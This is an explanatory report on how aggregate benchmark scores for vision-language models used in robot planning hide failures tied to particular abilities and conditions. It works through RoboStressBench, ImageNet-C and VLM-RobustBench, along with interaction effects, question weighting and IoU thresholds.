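# Why aggregate accuracy hides capability-specific failures in vision-language models used for embodied planning

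## What robot-planning benchmarks measure and how they combine results

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In robotics, the image usually comes from a camera on the robot, and the text is an instruction from a person. The model outputs text that the rest of the robot's software can use, such as the name of an object, a location in the image, a judgement about the scene, or a list of steps. Embodied planning means choosing the steps by which a robot or simulated agent reaches a goal in a physical scene.

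Researchers compare VLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right answers. A benchmark may hold thousands of questions about many kinds of scene, and its main result is often aggregate accuracy, a single score averaged over all questions, abilities and conditions. This score is useful for ranking models but much less useful for judging whether a particular robot can operate in a dark kitchen.

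### What a VLM does for a robot

Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, a developer guide to a commercial VLM for robots, includes a sample program that prompts the model to point to items in a photograph of fruit and kitchenware. The model returns a list of labels with coordinates, such as "small banana" at 376, 508, which give the vertical and horizontal position on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Another program can pass these coordinates to a robot arm. The model also breaks instructions into steps, so "put the apple in the bowl" becomes locate, grasp and place. Google calls these skills embodied reasoning, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version of the model, defines as the ability to tie objects and spatial concepts to the real world and to combine those signals for use in robots.

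A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, which a VLM of this sort does not do. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers build a VLA by further training a trained VLM to output actions. The survey traces the term to RT-2, a model that output robot actions as text tokens. VLMs and VLAs share most of their components, and another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishes them by their output.

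Many robots use both a VLM and a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a VLM that plans the task, watches video to judge progress, and leaves motor control to whichever VLA the developer has connected. If such a robot leaves a glass on the floor, the outcome alone does not show whether the VLM chose a bad step or the VLA failed to carry out a good one.

### Four abilities in one errand

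A household robot asked to fetch a glass from a cluttered table in a dim room needs at least four abilities. An ability, which many papers call a "capability," is one thing a task requires the model to do well.

Recognition means identifying the objects in a scene. For example, the model has to distinguish a transparent glass from jars, a bottle and a vase in poor light.

Spatial reasoning is working out where objects are relative to each other and to the robot. For example, a glass may stand behind a jug, so the arm cannot reach it from the front without hitting the jug.

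State understanding covers the condition of objects and the robot, such as whether a glass is full or empty, whether it stands upright, and whether the gripper has closed on it. It also includes knowing when a step has finished, which is hard. Hansen and Xu report a test in which the model assigned video frames to one of five bands of task progress, from just started to nearly done. Their new model chose the right band 57.4% of the time, while uniform guessing would give 20%.

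Planning is choosing the steps and their order. To bring someone a glass that is blocked by a jug, a robot has to move the jug, grasp the glass, lift it clear, and carry it to the person. A plan that grasps the glass before moving the jug contains all the right actions but still fails.

These boundaries are somewhat artificial. Deciding from a picture which object to move first is a planning question, but it also requires recognising the objects. Still, a model can have one ability without the other. It might correctly state that obstacles should be moved first but fail to detect the jug blocking the glass, or it might list every object on the table and then propose pulling the glass straight through the jug.

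### Test formats and their scores

The simplest format is multiple choice. The model gets an image, a question and a few possible answers, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing.

Grounding tests ask for a place instead of a letter. Grounding means pointing to, or drawing a box around, the object or place that a text names. If the model answers with a point, the point counts as correct when it falls inside the object's outline, which annotators have marked beforehand. If it answers with a box, the scorer measures how well the box matches a reference box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

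IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the reference box around a glass is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. The predicted box would pass a benchmark threshold of 0.50 but fail one of 0.95. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests VLMs under difficult viewing conditions, uses multiple choice, points and boxes.

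The third format lets the model act, usually in a simulator. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Each task is scored 1 if the final state of the simulated world satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise, and the success rate is the average score. The model can take at most 30 steps in the household tasks and fewer in the others.

Two success rates from the same benchmark can measure performance on quite different tasks, because what counts as a step varies a lot between environments. In the household environments, the model issues high-level actions such as "find an apple", and the simulator handles the movements. In the manipulation environment, the model controls an arm by outputting seven numbers at each step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

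The success rate measures what people want from a robot, but it gives no partial credit. A robot that finds the glass, moves the jug, grasps the glass and drops it a metre from its owner scores 0, the same as a robot that never finds the table.

### Two models with the same average

The difficulty with averaging shows up in an invented example with three abilities and an equal number of questions on each.

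| Ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 70% | 95% |
| Reasoning | 70% | 75% |
| Planning | 70% | 40% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |

A leaderboard would list these two models as tied. Model B is clearly the better choice for a robot that already has a good planner and only needs a model to identify what is on the table, but it is a poor choice for a robot that relies on the VLM to decide what to do. The two models would also differ on whole tasks. If each task needed one correct answer of each type and errors were independent, model A would complete about 34% of tasks (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70) and model B about 29% (0.95 × 0.75 × 0.40). These figures are only illustrative, because errors in a real robot are rarely independent.

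This can happen even with a well-made benchmark. An average of 70 across three scores requires only that they add up to 210. A very large number of score profiles meet that condition, including some that would be unsuitable for a kitchen robot.

Models with the same average score can have different strengths. Yang and colleagues divided their tasks into subsets meant to test different abilities, and two models of the time, Gemini-2.0-flash and InternVL2.5-38B-MPO, both averaged 48.7% on the navigation tasks. On the subset with long action sequences, Gemini scored 13.3% (8 of 60 tasks) and InternVL 36.7% (22 of 60). Gemini did better when the instruction identified the target by its colour or shape, scoring 51.7% to InternVL's 40.0%. Both models are old now and their scores are little guide to current models, but averaging can still hide differences like these.

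Even these subset scores mix several abilities, because they measure success on the whole task. Instructions in the colour-and-shape subset mainly test whether the robot can recognise colour and shape, but it still has to plan a route and move, and it can fail at either.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 benchmarks by what they report. Of these, 24 report only final outcomes such as success or accuracy. Another 25 add measures such as progress, cost or efficiency, but do not link them to a particular ability. The remaining 15 include at least one measure that is linked to a particular ability. Among the 41 benchmarks that involve robots or embodied agents, rather than web browsing or other computer work, 11 include such a measure. Planning is the least well measured ability in the group classed as robotic systems, where 13 of the 31 benchmarks require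 task-level planning for success but none scores it separately. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field, but they do suggest that benchmarks usually do not score abilities separately.

### Adding difficult conditions

The table so far has one column per model, and conditions add another dimension. A stressor is a condition that makes a task harder without changing its goal, such as low light, motion blur, or occlusion, where one object hides part of another. For example, the person still wants the glass when the lamp goes out. Severity is the strength of the stressor. Low light is more severe when the lamp barely glows than when it is at half power.

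Google warns developers in its guide that lighting and low colour contrast can affect object detection. Separate tests are needed to determine whether dim light also makes the model worse at estimating distances or choosing steps.

Researchers can measure it by putting the results in a grid, with abilities as rows and conditions as columns. Each cell holds the result for one ability under one condition. The example below uses model A again, with two invented outcomes for a dim room.

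| Ability | Normal light | Dim light, only recognition suffers | Dim light, everything suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Reasoning | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Planning | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **60%** | **60%** |

Average accuracy can fall by ten points in dim light because only recognition gets worse or because every capability does. If it is only recognition, a lamp or a better camera might fix the problem, but if every capability is affected, the problem is broader and engineers have less idea where to begin. Pooling normal and dim questions into one score hides even more, because the ten-point fall shrinks to five if half the questions come from each condition.

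Scores in different columns are comparable only if the questions are otherwise alike. If a benchmark's dim images show crowded cellars and its bright ones show tidy showrooms, the difference in score mixes the effects of darkness and clutter. A paired test avoids this by comparing the same question or task with and without the stressor, keeping the scene and correct answer the same.

### From image classifiers to robots

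This way of testing began with image classifiers, whose only task is to name what a picture shows. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used algorithms to damage test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each, for a total of 75 corruptions. Every damaged picture in the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has a clean original, which makes it a paired test.

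The benchmark's main score is also an average. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. They then averaged the 15 ratios into the mean Corruption Error, on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7. Its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57 for brightness changes to 89 for frosted-glass blur, so its advantage over AlexNet was large for the first and slight for the second. The paper prints all 15 figures next to the average, which alone would not show this variation.

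A network can also score better on corrupted images because it makes fewer mistakes on clean ones. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, the progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family almost disappeared. The newer networks were better at recognising objects but hardly better at withstanding corruption.

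ImageNet-C omits some conditions that matter for robots. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) pointed out that it includes several kinds of noise and blur but no occlusion, and no shifted or rotated images. A robot working at a cluttered table often encounters occlusion. ImageNet-C also tests only one ability, image classification, so it cannot show which abilities a corruption damages.

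Later researchers applied the method to harder tasks. Wu and colleagues trace its spread from image classification to object detection, then to labelling every pixel in an image, answering questions about images, and VLMs. It has since reached robots that act. Chen and colleagues list two extensions of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks: LIBERO-PRO, which adds visual and task changes, and LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven aspects of the test at five levels of difficulty. Each step added abilities to test, and therefore rows to the grid, so one overall score now covers more cells than it did in 2019.

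In what ways can an average score hide that a condition has damaged one ability but not another? How can researchers split the results by ability and condition so that the damage shows, while keeping the scores reliable enough to predict what a robot will do?

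## How different visual conditions affect different abilities

RoboStressBench, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, covers five kinds of task and 16 kinds of visual difficulty. They conclude from it that different physical conditions damage different abilities. This is plausible, but the benchmark's design supports it less firmly than their wording suggests.

### Sorting visual difficulties by their cause

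Where ImageNet-C damages finished photographs, Wu and colleagues start from how a photograph comes about, and write an image as

I = F(M, V, L, G)

In this formula, I is the image, M the surface materials, V the camera viewpoint, L the lighting, and G the geometry, meaning the shapes and arrangement of the objects. F is the physical process that turns M, V, L, and G into pixels. The formula is a way to sort difficulties by cause, and nobody calculates F in this work.

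It is a loose summary of the rendering equation, which computer graphics uses to calculate how much light leaves a point on a surface towards the camera. For each direction from which light arrives, the equation multiplies the strength of the light, how strongly the material reflects it towards the camera, and how squarely it hits the surface, then adds up the results over all directions. If a glass is on a table, swapping the plain tablecloth for a patterned one changes M, lowering the camera to table height changes V, switching off the lamp changes L, and putting a jug in front of the glass changes G. None of these changes affects the glass or the right answer to a question about it.

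Each of the four dimensions has between three and five categories, which makes 16 in all.

| Dimension | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Dark, light-absorbing surfaces; low contrast with the background; complex texture; transparency; mirror-like reflections | 2,785 |
| Viewpoint | Extreme camera angle; object cut off by the edge of the picture; very small object | 1,292 |
| Lighting | Whole picture too bright; part too bright; whole picture too dark; part too dark | 1,753 |
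| Geometry | Occlusion; soft objects bent or folded out of shape; stacked objects; clutter | 3,327 |

The last column adds up to 9,157, more than the benchmark's 7,183 examples, because one picture can have several labels. For example, a cluttered shelf may also be badly lit. The annotators also record one dominant dimension for each picture for use in the analysis.

### How the examples were made

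The largest group, 2,927 examples, comes from eight existing datasets, which the annotators searched for pictures that were already dark, cluttered or otherwise difficult. Another 1,660 are photographs that the researchers took themselves or found online, mainly on the stock-photo site Pexels.

Wu and colleagues made the remaining 2,596 by having an image-editing model, either Gemini-3-Pro-Image or Qwen-Image-Edit, add one stressor to an ordinary picture. They told the model which stressor to add and what to leave unchanged. In one prompt, they requested stronger light from the upper right and a bright, washed-out patch on the foreground surface, with the scene's structure and colours preserved as far as possible. For some clutter edits, they drew a red rectangle around the target object and told the model to keep everything inside it fixed, add clutter only outside it, and leave the rectangle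 out of the final picture.

Image editors do not reliably follow instructions like these, so six trained annotators checked every edited picture to confirm that the stressor was visible, the question still made sense, and the answer was correct. In grounding tasks, they kept the old point or box only if the target's position and outline had not changed, and otherwise marked the target again. They also labelled the natural photographs and wrote new questions where the old ones no longer fitted.

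| Task | What the model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Placement grounding | Mark a place where something could go | 949 |
| Target grounding | Mark the object that the text names | 3,411 |
| Spatial reasoning | Answer a multiple-choice question about where things are | 1,369 |
| State understanding | Answer a multiple-choice question about the condition of an object | 633 |
| Planning | Choose a step or plan from several options | 821 |

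No row in this table tests recognition alone. Target grounding comes closest, but it requires the model to identify the object and mark its position, so a bad bounding box could result from a failure at either.

### What the 16 models scored

The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest overall, at 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2%, Gemini-3.1 scored 44.8%, and InternVL3.5-14B scored lowest, at 29.9%. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have lowered the scores of models that do better when they reason at length.

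Larger models usually did better, but not always. Qwen3.5 scored 49.8% with 4 billion parameters and 58.0% with 27 billion, while InternVL3.5 scored 32.1% with 4 billion and slightly less with 14 billion.

The best model scored 58.1% overall, but this figure poorly describes its performance on almost every part of the benchmark. It scored 73.2% on pictures where the edge of the frame cuts off the object and 27.1% on pictures of stacked objects. Its task scores ranged from 42.5% on target grounding to 92.9% on planning. These scores are also averages, since each visual condition's score covers all tasks and each task's score covers all visual conditions.

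Wu and colleagues show the scores for each combination of task and stressor only in a plot, without printed values, and describe the pattern in words. Accuracy on both kinds of grounding and on spatial questions was generally lowest under geometry stress. In planning, however, several models held up fairly well under geometry stress and did worse under material or viewpoint stress. Some models' accuracy on state questions dropped noticeably under difficult lighting.

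The evidence that visual conditions affect abilities unevenly consists of a plot and words like "generally", "several" and "some". These show a pattern but not how large it is. The paper's introduction also goes beyond the results by stating that material and lighting stress more often affect recognition, which the benchmark never measures separately.

### Why a condition might hurt one ability more than another

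Wu and colleagues suggest that occlusion and clutter weaken localisation directly, because they hide objects or make the layout ambiguous. The rest of this explanation is conjecture, based on what visual evidence each task needs.

A model needs the outline of a glass to draw a box around it. Dim light darkens the glass and the table together, so the outline may still be visible. A jug in front of the glass hides part of the outline, and a second glass beside it gives the model another object it could plausibly box. A model can correctly report that there is a glass on the table and still draw a box that is too small because the jug hides the bottom half.

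Spatial questions depend on cues such as which object covers which and where two objects touch. These cues are hard to see in a pile of plates. State questions often depend on a small detail, such as the surface of the water in a glass or the gap between a gripper and a cup. Glare could hide that detail while leaving the object easy to recognise.

A multiple-choice planning question may need much less from the picture. The model has to identify roughly what is on the table, but it can learn from text that a jug in the way should be moved first. The options also help, because if all four plans mention a jug, there is probably one in the picture. Clutter would do little to weaken this evidence. A misleading surface or a strange camera angle might do more if it made the model mistake one object for another and choose a step that suits the wrong one.

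Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered 99.8% of the planning questions correctly with all the stressors mixed in, so no stressor that appears in many of those questions can have lowered its accuracy much. The other 15 models scored between 44.5% and 92.9% on the same questions.

Two studies of other kinds of images fit the idea that a visual condition's effect depends on the evidence a question requires, though neither tests that idea itself. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested how well VLMs reason about text in images with blur, snow, colour shifts and other damage. Performance dropped more on charts, tables and geometry diagrams than on street signs or documents. The paper suggests that this is because charts, tables and diagrams depend on fine visual detail. A person can read a blurred shop sign from its general shape, but the answer to a question about a bar chart may depend on a few pixels.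 In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) found that severe darkness pushed accuracy on questions about colours and room types below that of a model given no image, while accuracy on most other question types declined steadily.

### Calculating an interaction

If different visual conditions damage different abilities, the average for each condition and the average for each ability are not enough to describe how a model fails. They would be enough if clutter were worse than darkness for every ability and localisation were more fragile than planning under every condition.

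The claim that different visual conditions affect different abilities requires an interaction between ability and condition. The interaction is the part of the accuracy loss for each pairing that the average effects of that ability and that condition do not explain. Here is an invented example, with losses in percentage points between a clean picture and a difficult one.

| | Dark | Clutter | Average |
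|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Localisation | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| **Average** | 5 | 15 | 10 |

If the two effects merely added up, the expected loss in a cell would be

expected loss = average for the ability + average for the stressor − overall average

To find the expected loss for localisation in clutter, we add the average loss for localisation to the average loss in clutter, then subtract the overall average once because both averages already include it. This gives 15 + 15 − 10 = 20 points. The actual loss is 25 points, so the interaction is 5 points.

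For planning in clutter, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 5 + 15 − 10 = 10. The actual loss is 5, so the interaction is −5. In a two-by-two table, the four interactions always differ only in sign.

Localisation drops 20 points more in clutter than in darkness, while planning drops by the same amount in both. Some researchers would summarise this table with the difference between those two results, which is 20 points. That is four times the interaction of 5, although both numbers come from the same data, so a paper needs to state which one it reports.

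Suppose instead that planning lost 5 points in the dark and 15 in clutter, while localisation lost 10 and 20. Both abilities lose 10 more points in clutter than in the dark, and localisation loses 5 more points than planning in both conditions. Every interaction is therefore zero, even though all four losses are different.

Whether a visual condition seems to hurt one ability more than another can also depend on how the loss is measured. Suppose clutter reduces every ability to 80% of its clean score. An ability that starts at 90% falls to 72%, a loss of 18 points, and one that starts at 40% falls to 32%, a loss of 8. Clutter seems to hurt the first ability more when the loss is measured in points, but retention, the score under stress divided by the score without it, is 0.8 for both. An interaction between condition and ability is more convincing when it appears in both measures.

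### Does RoboStressBench show an interaction?

Only part of RoboStressBench allows a paired test, because 4,587 of its 7,183 examples (64%) are photographs that were difficult from the start and have no clean version for comparison. The main results therefore show how hard the stressed questions are, but not how much of that difficulty comes from the stress.

Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of the localisation questions about dark pictures and 30% of those about cluttered ones. If it would have scored 55% on both sets without the darkness or clutter, then darkness lowered its score by 5 points and clutter by 25, as in the table above. But the cluttered questions might come from a harder dataset, on which the model would have scored 35% even without the clutter. Clutter would then have lowered its score by only 5 points, and the benchmark scores would be the same.

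The questions for each stressor probably differ in difficulty even without the stressor, which makes the comparison unreliable. The benchmark combines eight source datasets, each with its own scenes and style of question. RoboRefIt, for example, comes from a project on grasping objects in cluttered indoor scenes, so it adds both clutter and difficult localisation questions.

Wu and colleagues compare accuracy on a subset of the edited pictures with accuracy on their clean originals, but they report the results by model family, not by ability. Splitting this comparison by ability and stressor would be the most direct test of their claim, and they already have the pictures for it.

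Another problem with the single-stressor scores is that each one mixes different tasks in different proportions. InternVL3.5-4B scored 55.0% on objects cut off by the frame and 45.5% on occluded ones, but only 13.4% on transparent objects and 9.5% on deformed soft objects. If the transparent and soft objects appear mostly in questions that ask for a box, those two low scores may reflect the model's weakness at drawing boxes more than an inability to see glass or cloth. Only 18.8% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.50, against 82.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The two small Molmo2 models are even worse at boxes and also score low on these categories, which makes this explanation more likely.

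Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions overlap, for example viewpoint with geometry and lighting with material. A strong lamp over a steel pan produces both mirror-like reflection, which counts as material stress, and glare, which counts as lighting stress. A glass half hidden by the edge of the picture is classed under viewpoint, but the same glass half hidden by a jug is classed under geometry. Assigning each picture one dominant dimension simplifies the analysis, but the other difficulty is still present. Wu and colleagues also warn that editing may have left artefacts in the images, so a model could fail because of an artefact rather than the intended stressor.

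Geometry stress may well make localisation hard, but RoboStressBench cannot rule out the alternative explanation that cluttered scenes happen to come with harder questions.

### Which distortions do the most damage

A paired test controls for how hard the questions were to begin with. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran paired tests on a large scale in *VLM-RobustBench*, using 49 distortions. Of these, 42 come in three strengths and seven are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 damaged versions of each picture. Their main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, and they tested two more that reason at length before answering.

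The questions come from two existing benchmarks. MMBench, which supplied 869 questions, mostly tests what a model can see in a picture. MMMU-Pro, which supplied 532, has professional-level questions with ten possible answers each, drawn from 30 subjects. The models answered every question with a clean picture, with each damaged version, and with no picture.

How bad a picture looks is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's accuracy. On MMBench, dimming pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across nine models, while mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it were behind slightly frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The dimming figure is uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.6 across all nine. But even 4.0 is well below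 the 7.0 points those Qwen models lost to mild glass blur.

Enlarging the picture sixfold and applying elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, caused the largest losses. The enlargement lowered scores by up to 33.9 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how VLMs process images. Most VLMs cut an image into small square patches and turn each patch into a set of numbers. Dimming changes all the pixels in a patch by the same factor, so edges and shapes stay where they were. Glass blur and elastic distortion move pixels, so the patch may no longer resemble anything the model saw in training. The researchers do not test this hypothesis, which could be done by comparing models that process images in different ways.

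Glass blur did less damage as it got stronger. The Qwen models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the three strengths, from weakest to strongest. The researchers treat this as evidence that visual severity and difficulty for a model are different things, but it might also be a quirk of the distortion. The only setting they list for glass blur is the amount of blurring, and heavier blurring may smooth over the pixels that the distortion has displaced.

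The 1.6-point figure is too optimistic for a robot in a dark kitchen, because the test photographs were dimmed digitally and lack the grain a real camera produces in low light. Saxena and colleagues tested this grain separately, as "shot noise". At its strongest, it lowered the scores of the Qwen models by 5.1 points and the Gemma model by 12.9. They did not test grain and dimming together.

### Visual questions and reasoning questions

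The same distortions did different amounts of damage on the two benchmarks. The table gives average losses in points over the nine models.

| Distortion | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| No colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |

Every loss is smaller on MMMU-Pro, as expected, because models can answer many of its questions from the text, and a damaged picture can hardly lower accuracy by more than a clean one raises it. Saxena and colleagues measured how much a clean picture raises accuracy compared with no picture, which they call visual gain. It was 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

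That explains only part of the difference, because the losses did not all shrink by about the same factor from MMBench to MMMU-Pro. The loss from inverted colours was about seven times smaller on MMMU-Pro, while the loss from glass blur was only about one and a half times smaller. As a share of the visual gain, inverted colours caused a larger loss than glass blur on MMBench (about 22% versus 17%) but a smaller one on MMMU-Pro (about 12% versus 46%).

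The formula from the worked example gives an expected loss of 9.1 + 5.75 − 6.3, or about 8.6 points, for inverted colours on MMBench. The actual loss was 10.1 points, so the interaction is about 1.5 points. This is smaller than the invented interaction, but it comes from real paired data and appears whether loss is measured in points or as a share of visual gain.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception depends on exact colours and reasoning does not. This is possible, but MMBench and MMMU-Pro differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The difference might come from the type of picture rather than the ability tested. A question about a photograph of a red car may become unanswerable when the car turns cyan, while a black-and-white circuit diagram remains readable with its colours inverted. Average clean accuracy also differs widely, at about 88% on MMBench and 36% on MMMU-Pro. On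 532 questions, a loss of 1.4 points is a net change of about seven answers per model.

The study also breaks down losses by question category within MMBench, which would avoid some of these problems. Questions about image style and questions comparing attributes of objects lost the most, at 5.3 points each. But these figures are averages over all the distortions, so they don't show which distortions affect each kind of question.

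### Equal losses from different mistakes

Even a paired loss for a single ability averages over different kinds of mistakes. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4-bit numbers, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Both are small enough to run on a robot or a phone.

On clean pictures, the two models made different kinds of mistakes. Erol took 100 wrong answers from each model on each of two datasets and had GPT-4o sort them by type. Among the captioning failures that fell into the three main types, the small model had missed a prominent object in 46.6%, compared with 17.2% for the larger model. The larger model more often found the right object but described it wrongly. On questions about pictures, 20.4% of the larger model's sorted failures were answers that would suit a typical scene of that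 kind but had little to do with the actual picture, compared with 4.2% of the small model's.

Erol then blurred 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly. Each model failed on three of the blurred pictures, so both lost 3 points. Erol's counts for the statistical test show that these were six different pictures, with no failure shared by both models. An engineer who looked only at the losses would see no difference between the models.

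Six pictures is a very small sample, and the margins of error on the losses range from 0 to 7 points. GPT-4o sorted the mistakes made on clean pictures using only the text, so it may have mislabelled some of them. The models also differ in size, compression and design, and Erol does not claim to know which of these differences caused their mistakes to differ.

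## How the question mix and scoring rules shape an overall score

A benchmark's overall score depends on how much weight it gives each ability, even if it measures every ability perfectly. Its designers set these weights, often unintentionally, when they choose how many questions of each kind to include and what counts as a correct answer.

An overall score is a weighted sum:

A = Σ w_c A_c

A_c is the score on category c, which could be an ability, a condition or a single cell. The category's weight is w_c, and the weights add up to 1. An item-weighted average counts every question equally, so a category's weight is its share of the questions. An equal-weighted average gives every category the same weight, however many questions it has.

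### Question counts as weights

RoboStressBench appears to calculate its overall score by weighting each task's score by its number of questions. Applying this method to the five published task scores reproduces 13 of the 16 overall scores to within 0.1 points and the other three to within 0.8. The last column below shows how far the overall score would drop if a model lost 20 points on one task and none on the others.

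| Task | Questions | Weight | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement grounding | 949 | 13.2% | 2.6 |
| Target grounding | 3,411 | 47.5% | 9.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1,369 | 19.1% | 3.8 |
| State understanding | 633 | 8.8% | 1.8 |
| Planning | 821 | 11.4% | 2.3 |

The two grounding tasks make up 61% of the questions and planning makes up 11%. If a model's planning accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, it would choose the wrong step twice as often, but its overall score would fall by only 2.3 points. A loss of about 5 points in target grounding would lower the overall score by the same amount.

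Equal weights change the order of the best models. The table shows the overall scores Wu and colleagues reported and two recalculations from their published task scores, with each model's rank in brackets. The first recalculation weights each of the five tasks at 20%. The second pools the questions from the two grounding tasks into one ability and weights each of the four resulting abilities at 25%.

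| Model | Reported | Five equal tasks | Four equal abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.1 (1) | 65.5 (1) | 69.7 (2) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.0 (2) | 63.9 (3) | 66.2 (4) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.3 (3) | 62.8 (5) | 65.3 (5) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 55.9 (4) | 64.2 (2) | 70.3 (1) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 55.8 (5) | 63.6 (4) | 67.2 (3) |

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B can rank fourth, second or first with the same answers, depending on how the overall score is calculated. Equal weights help it because its near-perfect planning score counts for more. But its first place is fragile, because averaging the two grounding scores instead of pooling their questions puts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B back in front by 0.2 points.

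Equal weighting is also a choice, because the result depends on how someone divides the tasks. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found the same problem in averages over whole benchmarks. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks related to robotics. Two of the benchmarks test pointing and rank models almost identically, so an equal-weighted average counts pointing twice. Another pair, which tests spatial relations, depth and counting, overlaps just as much. When they merged each pair into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dropped eight places, and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine. They do not claim that the new ranking is correct.

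A task's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely models' scores on it vary. Planning scores in RoboStressBench range from 44.5% to 99.8%, while spatial reasoning scores range from 62.9% to 80.3%. With equal weights, the gap between the best and worst planning scores contributes about 11 points to the overall score, and the gap in spatial reasoning contributes about 3.5. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes the related point that simple averages give extra weight to tasks with more room for improvement. One remedy it lists is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks, but this treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 20.

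### A scoring rule is also a weight

The rule for marking an answer correct can matter as much as the number of questions. Wu and colleagues calculate the grounding score by averaging point accuracy with the share of predicted boxes that reach an IoU of 0.95. This threshold is so strict that, for the 100 by 200 pixel box around the glass in the earlier example, a prediction that is off by 3 pixels sideways fails.

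People would often fail a 0.95 IoU threshold too. In *ChildGaze* (2026), two annotators drew boxes around faces and hands in video frames, with a mean IoU of 0.81 between matched boxes. Five annotators who outlined objects in kitchen videos for the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) agreed more closely, with a mean IoU of 0.90. These averages don't show how many pairs passed 0.95, and outlines aren't directly comparable to boxes, but the results suggest that a model can lose points at this threshold just because an annotator drew the edge slightly differently.

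GPT-5.5 shows how much the threshold matters.

| Model | Points | Boxes, IoU 0.50 | Boxes, IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.3% | 83.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 80.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.4% | 79.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 58.3% | 60.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50.1% | 80.4% | 26.6% |

GPT-5.5 has the third-best point accuracy of the 16 models. Its boxes are about as good as those of the small Qwen models at an IoU threshold of 0.50, but at 0.95 it falls below all nine Qwen models. It usually finds the right object but places the edges of the box less exactly.

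Moving the threshold to 0.50 would raise GPT-5.5's overall score by roughly 20 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by roughly 17, closing most of the 3.5-point gap between them. It would also put Qwen3-VL-4B ahead of Gemini-3.1, which leads by 1.6 points under the strict rule. These estimates assume the grounding score is a plain average of its point and box results. The better threshold depends on the robot. A loose box is enough to steer an arm towards a glass, but gripping a thin handle may need a tighter one.

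Some of GPT-5.5's low box score may come from the 64-token limit on answers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, GPT-5.5 reasons before answering by default, and its hidden reasoning counts towards the output limit. A model can therefore run out of tokens before it produces any visible answer, and OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. The limit can't explain the gap between 80.3% and 15.0%, however, because an answer without a box fails at both thresholds.

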